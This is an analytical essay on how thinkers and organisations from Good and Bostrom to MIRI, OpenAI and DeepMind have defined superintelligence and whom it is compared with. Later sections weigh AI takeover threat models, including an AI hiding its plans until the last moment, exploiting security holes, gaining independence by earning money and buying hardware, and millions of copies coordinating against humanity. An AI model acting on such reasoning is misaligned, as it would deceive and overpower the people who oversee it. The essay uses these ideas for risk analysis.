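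Neither man's argument depended on a system beating the best individual, or even the best company. A system that took over most industries would have to outgrow everyone else put together, including their AIs. That is in one way a stricter standard than Genewein and colleagues' later version of the humanity standard, which limits the humans to the technology of 2010.

### Four hundred mice

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make Good's argument rigorous in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, was at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster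 or a deliberate decision prevents it.

Chalmers relied on a version of Good's reasoning for the step to AI++. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. So if humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself.

The word "humans" changes meaning during the argument. AI+ is defined as more intelligent than each individual human, but the machine was built by humans working together. A machine just ahead of the cleverest person alive might be the product of several thousand people, and the definition doesn't imply that it could do their job alone.

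AI++ closes the gap. Four hundred mice are no better than one at designing a chip, and if a machine were as far above engineers as engineers are above mice, the number of engineers would probably stop mattering. But Chalmers's argument is supposed to end with AI++, and it starts with only AI+. He defines AI+ by the individual standard with no required margin, so it needs copying or speed even more than Good's machine does.

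It is also hard to say how far a person is beyond a mouse, and Hanson's doubts about a single scale of intelligence apply here too. Chalmers partly answered this by writing that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, if some capacity helps a system create others with more of the same capacity and other important abilities increase with it. The ability to design AI is an obvious candidate. A design team also has that ability, so one could state the argument in terms of an AI that surpasses the team, and the conclusion would then follow.

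In *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers drops the mouse comparison and describes superintelligence as intelligence "of far greater than human levels". That description doesn't specify how much greater, or which humans he meant.

A more recent critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, uses a different comparison in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. If intelligence translated directly into output, a team of 400 average engineers would do more work than a machine two orders of magnitude above the average engineer, which would do the work of 100, but less than a machine three orders of magnitude above, which would do the work of 1,000.

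Most of Thorstad's argument is about growth and would hold under any definition, but one part applies directly to the chip example. He cites economists' finding that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 400 copies multiplied the team's effort by six, so an 18-fold increase in difficulty would outweigh that gain by a factor of three.

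## How did Bostrom's 2014 book change the definition?

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes from a group that read the book on LessWrong that year, quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because the definition mentions only "humans", it permits the move that Good and Chalmers both made in their arguments, from beating each human to beating humans together. The table compares it with Bostrom's 1997 wording.

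| | 1997 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | "much smarter than" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Humans | "the best human brains" | "the cognitive performance of humans" |
| Range | "practically every field" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Named abilities | Scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills | None |

Bostrom still compared superintelligence with "the best human brains" in his answer to *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), the online magazine Edge's annual question to scientists and writers.

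The new comparison can be easier or harder to meet than the old one, depending on what "humans" means. If it means typical people, a system as good as a competent professional in each field might qualify without beating any leading expert, since a typical person can't read an X-ray, draft a will or design a bridge. If it means all people working together, the system would have to be far better than Boeing at building airliners, for example.

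The other changes mostly loosen the definition. The phrase "of interest" lets someone set aside domains that don't matter, and social skills are no longer named, so a machine with poor ones isn't automatically ruled out. Narrow systems still don't qualify. Bostrom's example was the chess program Deep Fritz, which is clever only within chess.

Bostrom may have thought that it made little difference which humans a superintelligence was compared with. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a 2015 review in the journal *Futures*, Brundage reports that Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in comparing a village idiot with Einstein. The gap between those two is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so it hardly matters which of them is the baseline. The baseline matters a good deal for a machine only somewhat cleverer than Einstein, and the comparison doesn't help when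 the baseline is a group.

The book's third chapter also defines a superintelligence as one that greatly outperforms "the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains. Bostrom admitted that this was still quite vague. This version again compares superintelligence with the best people, but "many" domains is a weaker requirement than "virtually all", and "current" limits the comparison to human minds at a particular time.

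### Faster minds

The third chapter divides superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry takes the human mind in this definition to be a typical one.

Bostrom's simplest example is an upload on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he wrote that at ten thousand times human speed it could get through a book in seconds and a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The outside world would seem to run in slow motion. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall of one metre, an hour and a quarter is closer.)

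In *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's discussion of this chapter, Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the group, asked how much faster the economy would grow if everyone were ten times faster. One reader considered the effect of speed alone by imagining instead that physics had become ten times slower. Crops, smelting and shipping would all seem slower, while email would hardly change. He expected a burst of growth as industry adapted to the faster workers, then slower growth.

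Speed superintelligence is close to the transhumanist FAQ's weak superintelligence and has the same problem. An uploaded clerk, however fast it runs, may never become more creative than the best physicist. The clerk could meet the third chapter's definition more easily than the second chapter's, because "many" domains need not include creativity.

### Seven quadrillion people

A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry, it must as a whole perform far better, over many very general domains, than "any current cognitive system".

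Companies, academic fields, countries and humankind are all collective intelligences in Bostrom's sense, because they can split a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. They cannot also be collective superintelligences, although a Lifeboat Foundation summary of the book suggests they can. A collective superintelligence must far outperform every current cognitive system, and each of these groups is itself a current cognitive system.

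A group therefore has to meet a much higher standard than a single mind, which has to outperform the best people. The group has to outperform every existing group, including humanity, by a wide margin. But Bostrom had also dropped his 1997 rule that companies can't qualify because they are not intellects, so a company could now, in principle, become a superintelligence if it performed well enough.

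To show how good that is, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times as many people, or about seven quadrillion. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He thought new ideas would arrive so fast that MegaEarth's civilisation would be a collective superintelligence.

Phil Goetz, a member of the reading group, objected that a shortage of geniuses is not what holds science back. Europe had Newton in 1700, when its population was under 200 million. Using four lists of significant advances, Goetz found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what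 their colleagues produce.

Grace replied that he had picked Newton's Europe because it had Newton. Luke Somers, who had done experiments on graphene, thought the easy discoveries were used up, a view Chollet later shared. The first graphene paper had needed a fairly simple experiment, but within a few years a publishable one needed several flawless layers stacked and wired with great precision. Goetz's figures seem to imply that science would keep its present pace with the staff it had in the 1700s, which Somers also doubted.

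The disagreement affects Bostrom's conclusion about MegaEarth. If a civilisation's output grows as Nᵃ, where N is its population, then MegaEarth, with a million times as many people as Earth, produces 10⁶ᵃ times as much. That means a million times Earth's output if a = 1, a thousand times if a = ½, and no increase if a = 0, which is roughly the value Goetz's figures suggest. Bostrom's conclusion holds even if returns diminish quite strongly, but not if they diminish as much as Goetz's figures suggest.

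Better connections between people could have the same effect as more people. Bostrom suggested that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, had raised collective intelligence so much that another innovation on that scale would produce a collective superintelligence. He was writing after the invention of email and video calls, so he evidently didn't think they had done this. He also thought present humanity could count as "approaching superintelligence" by the standards of the Pleistocene (the period of the ice ages), because population alone had grown at least a thousandfold since then.

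### Minds that are better in kind

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom explained this using the gap between humans and other animals, and the example of people who lack a mental ability that others have. All humans may lack further abilities. A reader in the group mentioned Yudkowsky's idea of a part of the mind specialised for computer code, which might notice bugs as easily as people recognise objects.

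Bostrom thought that quality superintelligence would be the most capable form, though only "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other forms could not solve in practice. For example, he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He had already suggested in his Edge answer that machines' qualitative advantages might matter more than their speed and memory.

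He also drew some evidence from isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, which have skills that no other animal has but take no part in modern civilisation. Bostrom inferred that people owe their achievements largely to the design of their brains, and less to belonging to a giant collective. Grace wasn't sure that this follows, because even an isolated band inherits what many earlier generations learned and passed on in speech, as Bostrom had conceded in a footnote. The hunter-gatherers show that a small living group is enough, but not what a human brain could do without that inherited knowledge.

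Another footnote returned to the argument that a patient human with enough paper could carry out any computation, so differences in quality might only be differences in speed. One reader replied that making a system faster steadily reduces the time it needs for each task, while improving its methods can suddenly make some hopeless tasks easy.

Search methods illustrate this. If a method needs n² steps for n items, a million items take 10¹² steps. A better method that needs n log₂ n steps takes about 2 × 10⁷, or 50,000 times fewer. For ten million items, it takes about 430,000 times fewer steps. The better method's advantage grows with the size of the problem, while the advantage of faster hardware stays the same. If quality works like this, some speed-up could match it on any single task, but no single speed-up could match it on all of them.

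### How each form could produce the others

Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first building a more suitable system. He argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but not in indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. A fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one, and a large enough collective could do the same research in parallel.

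By this reasoning, ordinary humanity may have the same indirect reach, if it can eventually build a superintelligence. Bostrom recognised this, but answered that any of the three forms could create the other two much sooner than people could create any of them starting from now. The forms are therefore equivalent only given enough time for one to create the others. That is a good reason not to worry about which form comes first in the long run, but it does little to help decide whether a particular machine can outperform a drug company over the next five years.

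### Is a million copies one mind or many?

Suppose an AI model thinks about as well as a capable person, and its owners can run either a million copies at human speed or one copy a million times faster. Either way, they get about 2,700 years of thinking a day. The single fast copy is a speed superintelligence. The million copies are a collective, and they fall far short of Bostrom's test for collectives, since Walmart already employs about two million people. So under Bostrom's definitions, whether the same model with the same computing power counts as a superintelligence depends on how its owners run it.

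There is a case for setting different bars for a fast mind and a group. Grace argued that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, because it doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues or divide the task. Someone ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would. A group may gain from its members' different knowledge and approaches, but identical copies would start without that advantage. Still, a fast mind and a group are equally good at work that divides easily, such as checking a million separate documents, and for that work the different bars are hard to justify.

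Copies can also work together more closely than employees can, because they can share memories and may have the same goals. Bostrom thought that a group whose members became more integrated might eventually become a single mind. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he asks whether the internet might become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house one unified intellect. He gave no rule for when many minds become one. Owners who improved the links between their copies would therefore make the system more capable, and at some point the system would also be judged by an easier test.

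Distance could have the opposite effect by slowing communication within a single mind. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the world, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a person. If that mind's hardware were spread over several continents, messages between its parts would seem to take hours, and it might be more accurate to call it a group.

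### Does the threshold rise as humanity improves?

Bostrom measured collectives against "the performance levels of the present", meaning the early twenty-first century. Because that benchmark is fixed, humanity could in principle become a superintelligence by growing and organising itself better. The world's population has grown by only about a seventh since 2014, while Bostrom's hypothetical MegaEarth has a million times as many people as Earth.

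In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace questioned whether such a threshold was useful, since it depends on when one draws it and differs between kinds of system. She argued that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one should expect something similar when an organisation does.

Rob Bensinger replied that Bostrom's definitions were rough. He thought Bostrom really cared about something other than humanity that could vastly outperform the entire human race and that no rival could resist. Walmart and South Korea are more capable than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincible. On this reading, the machine should be compared with the humans alive when it arrives. Bostrom would not be much concerned about a machine built in 2100 that far outdid the people of 2014 but was stupid compared with its contemporaries.

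Bensinger's reading fits the book's warnings better than Bostrom's own definitions do, because a machine has to overpower the people who exist at the time. But it makes the threshold rise as people improve, which contradicts the fixed date. The difference is small if superintelligence arrives while human institutions are much as they were in 2014, but it could be large if people first spend decades improving them with the help of weaker AI.

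### Better at what?

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, complained that Bostrom had defined superintelligence without ever defining intelligence. Engineers can measure a machine tool's precision by how closely its parts match their specified size. Lawrence thought that without a similar measure, Bostrom could pick out different aspects of intelligence and combine them into worst cases. He proposed defining intelligence as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

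He also doubted that a machine could outperform people in every respect. Humans can think far more than they can communicate, while computers can share results about as fast as they produce them. If human emotional intelligence developed because of this limit on communication, a machine without the limit might be unable to reproduce it. This would be a serious problem for Good's definition, which requires superiority in "all" intellectual activities. Bostrom required only "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine could lack human emotional intelligence and still qualify.

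The complaint about measurement is harder to answer. People can compare performance without agreeing on what intelligence is, as they do with chess ratings, but someone has to choose the tasks. Bostrom did not specify whose interest makes something a "domain of interest".

Brundage admired the book but raised a related difficulty. He thought settling disputes about an intelligence explosion would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and AI researchers had not agreed on one. He quoted Hanson, who regarded "intelligence" as just a name for having many good mental modules. On that view, there is no single part to improve to raise intelligence.

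Brundage also quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that the growing complexity of problems might stop machines at about human intelligence, though with quick access to much more knowledge. Bengio considered this very different from superintelligence. The difference is less clear under Bostrom's 2014 definition, because such a machine could greatly outperform an unaided person wherever knowledge helps. Bengio would presumably reply that people might have the same access by then, in which case whether the machine counts as superintelligent depends on what tools the humans may use.

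### Bostrom in 2026

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) chose not to give a precise definition of superintelligence or of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks). He says his argument does not depend on exactly where the line between them is drawn. He examines when launching superintelligence would benefit people alive today, given that it might kill everyone.

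In his simplest model, people without superintelligence live another 40 years on average. If it arrives safely, medicine cuts everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people live 60 years instead of 40. If life is no better in other ways, the highest acceptable x drops to 33%.

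He is right that neither calculation needs an exact boundary between AGI and superintelligence. But whether the 1,400-year or the 60-year figure applies depends on what the system can do, and he expects a superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases. Medical researchers working together have not come close to that, so a system that was only better than the best individual researcher might well leave people with the 60-year figure.

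## Why do some writers on AI risk compare it with all of humanity?

Writers who fear that an AI might kill or overpower everyone often compare it with all of humanity, because humanity is what it would have to defeat. An AI that could outwit the best security engineer would still have thousands of others looking for it, and other people control the power stations, chip factories and armies. These writers make the comparison to judge who would win a conflict, whereas Kurzweil compared machines with all human intelligence to estimate when the singularity would happen.

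In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, said there was no one standard definition. He described an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, "likely every human combined". By saying "likely", he stopped short of making the humanity standard a strict requirement. But he thought that describing the AI as an Einstein at everything would undersell the gap, which he compared to the one between an average person and a mouse or an ant. If the gap were that large, the number of people would hardly matter, as with Chalmers's mice.

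Keep the Future Human counts a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms "collective human expertise", and suggests that dealing with such a system would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

### The wording in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use several standards in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book, quotes the main passages. Early on, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are concerned about AI "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively", which is the humanity standard. Almost immediately, they add that one might call such AI artificial superintelligence once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". This is the individual standard, and it doesn't require AI to exceed humans by any particular margin.

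Their later definition again requires a wide margin, describing a superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of problem that involves predicting the world or steering it towards a chosen result. They sensibly exclude problems that people already solve about as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful adult can play perfectly.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the book's website, distinguishes "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, although top people may still beat it at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor "real-world groups of humans" can compete with it in any practically important domain. This standard requires a system to beat only groups that actually exist, whereas Genewein and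 colleagues imagine an ideally coordinated group of experts.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the two terms interchangeably in the book. They also call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, and the takeover story in the book's second part begins with an AI only slightly smarter than people.

The book's main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The breadth of that claim depends on how superintelligence is defined. If a system only has to be much better than each individual person, the claim includes systems that a competent government might still be able to shut down. Comparing the system with all of humanity limits the claim to systems that all of us together could not outthink, and a reader could reasonably accept this narrower claim while rejecting the broader one.

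### A definition for a treaty

MIRI has also drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) first defines superintelligence informally as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", without specifying which humans. The draft treaty itself defines it as any AI whose thinking is so far beyond human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

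That definition is a version of the humanity standard, but it is based on whether an AI could defeat humanity, not whether it could outperform humanity at a set of tasks. An AI could meet it despite writing worse poetry than people do, while one that beat every individual in every field would not meet it if people were well enough defended.

The treaty's definition also changes what critics of the book have to argue about. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Under the treaty's definition, an AI that was bound to fail would not be a superintelligence, so the open question becomes whether anyone is likely to build an AI that would succeed.

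Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the draft limits how much computing can be used in training. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and requires approval for runs of more than 10²². Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it.

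The draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. A company that repeated that run without permission would legally be trying to build a superintelligence, even though R1 came nowhere near meeting the definition. In practice, then, inspectors would enforce the computing limits and rarely need to decide whether a particular AI could destroy humanity.

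### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

By January 2026, people on LessWrong were arguing about whether "superintelligence" was still a useful word for AI far beyond humanity. One member wrote that the word now covered everything from AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity to AI that was very good at some coding tasks but could not stay focused or generalise well. The member proposed calling the first kind "overwhelming superintelligence" and was willing to let "superintelligence" take on looser meanings.

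The new term's clumsiness was part of its appeal, because a term that people avoid in casual conversation is less likely to drift in meaning. Anyone who defends a simple word has to keep correcting how others use it. The writer's example of a useful clumsy term was "transformative AI", the funder Open Philanthropy's term for AI powerful enough to change society radically.

The proposal also reflected a disagreement about danger. The writer did not think that an AI smarter than any one person was inherently very threatening, and thought people could build one without everyone dying. An overwhelming superintelligence would be so far ahead that humanity would have to change fundamentally to keep up. People might have to enhance their own intelligence, for example, or put carefully controlled AIs in charge of the whole world's security.

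Several commenters wanted to keep the word "superintelligence". One quoted Bostrom's 2014 definition and could not remember anyone, until very recently, using the word for AI that beat most people at some specific tasks. By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue would be a superintelligence, and perhaps a pocket calculator too. The same commenter did not want social media hype to determine which words people could use for careful thinking. Another pointed out that Superman is in a different category from the strongest human, not just slightly stronger. This commenter still accepted that a new term was needed, because marketing was gradually taking over the old one.

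The defenders are right that the word "superintelligence" has usually implied a wide margin, as it did for both Good and Bostrom. They have less historical support for requiring a superintelligence to surpass humanity as a whole. Good's definition and Bostrom's first one compare the AI with individual people, so an AI far ahead of every person but behind humanity as a whole would have qualified. The term "overwhelming superintelligence" therefore changes the standard from the best person to all of humanity.

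### How much of humanity would an AI face?

Humanity has never acted as one, which is a serious problem for the standard of being smarter than all of humanity. A commenter in the same discussion observed that if people used only a fraction of their power against an AI, it might win without being as smart as all of them together.

Suppose humanity's total ability to solve problems is 100, in made-up units, but governments and companies can use only 5 units in time. An AI with 6 units would have the advantage, even though it would not be close to superintelligent by the humanity standard.

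Surprise affects that fraction. People might muster 2 units if the AI concealed its plans until the last moment, but might muster 40 with a year's warning, even though the AI would be equally intelligent in both cases. Defences matter for the same reason. Another commenter objected to the phrase "overwhelmingly superintelligent" because whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their precautions as well as its intelligence.

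A third commenter proposed "takeover-capable AI" instead. The term names what people are worried about, and it doesn't imply that an AI would need a whole different category of intelligence to take over. But it describes the AI's surroundings as well as the AI. An AI could stop being takeover-capable just because engineers fixed the security holes it would have used. This makes the term useful for deciding whether an AI is safe to switch on, but less useful for comparing two AIs.

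Takeover also differs from destruction, which is the treaty's test. An AI that could release a deadly virus might be able to kill everyone without being able to run the power stations it needed afterwards. Another term from the discussion, "independence-gaining" AI, means an AI that can obtain energy, hardware and whatever else it needs without further human help. For example, an AI on the internet might do paid work and order computer parts by post. How intelligent it would have to be depends on its equipment, and an AI that already controlled a factory could probably manage with less.

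The commenter who proposed "takeover-capable AI" also claimed that individuals only slightly more intelligent than their rivals had repeatedly conquered most of the world. This is an exaggeration, since no conqueror has ruled most of the world. But dictators and conquerors have often gained power over millions of people without being the cleverest person in the country, let alone cleverer than all their subjects combined. They usually had followers who did much of the work, and an AI might recruit human followers too.

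Bourgon's own illustration supports this objection. He asked listeners to imagine people who had never seen a gun watching a European ship arrive. They might reason that it couldn't hold enough men to defeat them, and then discover that the crew could kill from a distance. The crew didn't need to be more intelligent than the people on the shore, because they had better weapons, which a much larger society had developed over centuries. Bourgon expects a superintelligence to invent its own equivalent of the gun. That takes far more ability than using one, so an AI that stole existing weapons could be dangerous with less ability than he describes.

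In the Clearer Thinking interview, Spencer Greenberg raised the related objection that the smartest people do not run the world. Bourgon answered that he includes persuasion among the abilities an AI could have, whether or not people call it intelligence. That accounts for the charismatic politician who is bad at mathematics, but it doesn't show that an AI must be more persuasive than all of humanity before it can take power, because a politician only has to persuade enough people.

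### One system or a million?

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI might be able to defeat all of humanity even if it were no smarter than individual people. He imagined an AI, developed around 2036, that could do roughly anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Since training it would take much more computing than running it, he estimated that its owner could use the computers that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

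That would be more than a thousand times as many workers as Google employed, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would have reason to worry about that population even if none of its members was a genius.

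*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the EA Forum, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of copies arriving as new workers in about a year, and whether the copies would be much use outside certain sectors. It still describes a takeover as plausible, and does not present it as depending on such large numbers.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the European Union's AI Office, argues against the main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The author imagines an AI as smart, cooperative and benevolent as some of the author's friends. Billions of copies, each running at a hundred times human speed, would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economic output and war, and so meet the book's definition of superintelligence. But if the copies also watched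 one another for bad behaviour, they would probably not kill everyone.

The author admitted that relying on such a plan would be deeply irresponsible and offered it only to show that the book's claim is false if taken literally. One reader compared this to answering a warning about nuclear war by pointing out that a country could fire all its missiles into the ocean. Another replied that a civilisation of AIs differs from a single AI in many ways and might build something much more dangerous.

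The argument works only if billions of copies count as one superintelligence. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* dismisses the objection that they are a collective as an "annoying semantic argument", because companies already run several instances of an AI in parallel to solve one problem. But someone has to decide where one system ends. A commenter in the "overwhelming superintelligence" discussion listed some possible units:

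- one line of reasoning;
- everything that one person or company owns;
- everything that runs the same program;
- everything that pursues the same goals.

By the third rule, a chatbot talking to ten million customers is one system. By the first, it is at least ten million.

The commenter proposed judging instances together to the extent that they can coordinate. The most cautious estimate of the risk would compare all machine intelligence with all human intelligence, or, more precisely, with the part that humans can coordinate. This is a good rule because it applies the same limit to both sides, counting only the people who can work together and only the AI instances that can do so.

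### What a hundred thousand copies can do

Suppose the best researcher in the world produces one unit of useful work a year, the best laboratory produces 1,000, and all the people who could realistically coordinate produce 30,000. A new AI model matches the best researcher, so a single copy doesn't exceed even the individual standard. But its owner runs 100,000 copies. Their combined output depends on how much effort they lose to duplicated work, waiting and misunderstandings.

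| Effort left after losses | Combined output | Compared with the laboratory | Compared with coordinated humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 100 times as much | 3.3 times as much |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 times as much | One third |
| 0.5% | 500 | Half | One sixtieth |

With perfect coordination, the copies together beat everyone, although no copy is better than the best person. If poor coordination wastes 90% of their effort, they still meet the organisation standard for this kind of work but not the humanity standard. If it wastes 99.5%, they do worse than the laboratory.

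It is hard to say which row is realistic. James Evans and his colleagues recently discussed the prospect of a collective superintelligence of AI agents in an essay in *Science*. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but sceptical reply, describes their argument as starting from the fact that humans together can solve problems that no individual could. People do this with the help of institutions they have spent centuries improving, and copies of a new AI might or might not be able to use them.

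Even perfect coordination can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. A project might take 1,000 years of work, of which 990 can be divided among any number of workers and 10 cannot. A thousand of the best researchers would finish it in about 11 years, and a million copies of the model working at the same speed would need just over 10. If the copies ran a hundred times faster, they would finish in about five weeks, provided they never had to wait for a physical experiment. For work like this, the hundredfold speed in the AI Office employee's example matters far more than the billions of copies.

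Copies may also make the same mistakes. People caught one another's bad suggestions in the group experiments that AI Impacts summarises, but a copy is unlikely to notice an error that it would have made itself. Suppose that the model checks plans for dangerous flaws and misses 10% of them, including 4% that no copy can ever see. However many copies check a plan, they will still miss at least 4% of the flaws. Three mediocre human reviewers, who each miss 30% but make their mistakes independently, would all miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time:

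0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Real reviewers share some blind spots, so their result would be worse than this. But the example shows that a million copies of a very good reviewer can do worse than a few different people.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* acknowledges that one bad input could corrupt every copy, and suggests giving each copy slightly different filters and software for rewording its inputs. This could stop an attack that depends on exact wording, but would probably do less about a false belief that all the copies had learned in training.

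Shared flaws also affect which side the copies would take in a conflict. A common objection to Karnofsky's scenario is that many companies and governments would have AIs, and these would keep one another in check. In Cold Takes, he answers that this would not help if the AIs coordinated against people. In the example above, if 60,000 perfectly coordinated copies turned on humanity and the other 40,000 helped it, the human side would have 70,000 units against 60,000. But copies of a single model might well not divide like that, since whatever made one rebel would probably be present in all the others.

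## How do laboratories, campaigners and lawmakers define it now?

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026). The limit's effect would depend heavily on which people they mean. An AI could be well past a limit set relative to the best single expert but still far below one set relative to all of humanity.

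The word "superintelligence" has spread from forecasts into the names of company teams, a petition with more than 70,000 signatures and bills in the US Congress. Few of these texts specify which humans superintelligence is being compared with.

### OpenAI's comparisons

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". How it compares with humans therefore depends on the definition of AGI. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That covers only paid work, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones.

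The three men also forecast, in a passage that *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI* quotes, that within ten years AI might outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as "one of today's largest corporations". This resembles the organisation standard, but a corporation's output depends partly on the volume of work it does. A million copies of a competent clerk might match that output without any copy having a better idea than a human clerk.

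Altman came closer to the organisation standard in an interview with the journalist Cleo Abram in August 2025. He said a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it could do better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and run the company better than he could.

OpenAI has also promised to push for policies that protect people once AI is "outperforming the smartest humans", even when those humans have AI to help them. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, limited the humans to the technology of 2010. OpenAI's comparison is difficult to make because someone has to choose which AI the humans use, and it has to be weaker than the one being tested.

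The same difficulty affects the proposed limit. In a statement that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that the limits could increase with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". Suppose that an AI's ability is M, an unaided expert's is h, and an expert who uses the AI gains a fraction c of its ability. If the AI may be at most k times as capable as the expert it helps, then

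M ≤ k(h + cM),

which gives M ≤ kh / (1 − kc) as long as kc is below 1. With k = 1.5 and an expert who gets no help, the AI may be one and a half times as capable as the expert. If the expert gains half of the AI's ability, it may be six times as capable as the unaided expert. If k then rises to 2, there is no limit at all, because each improvement in the AI raises human ability by enough to permit it. These numbers are invented, but any limit "relative to people" needs a rule about which tools count as part of the person.

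In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is probably too harsh, because OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. How much this requirement limits developers depends largely on who judges the safeguards.

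Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity usually measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word one chance in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives it one chance in four has a perplexity of 4. Comparing perplexities can show that a new model predicts better than an old one, but not whether it would outperform a surgeon, a government ministry or all of humanity working together.

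### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. According to METR, the lowest of the paper's five levels, "Emerging", is for systems that match unskilled humans. The next three require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* equates the top level, which requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, with superintelligence.

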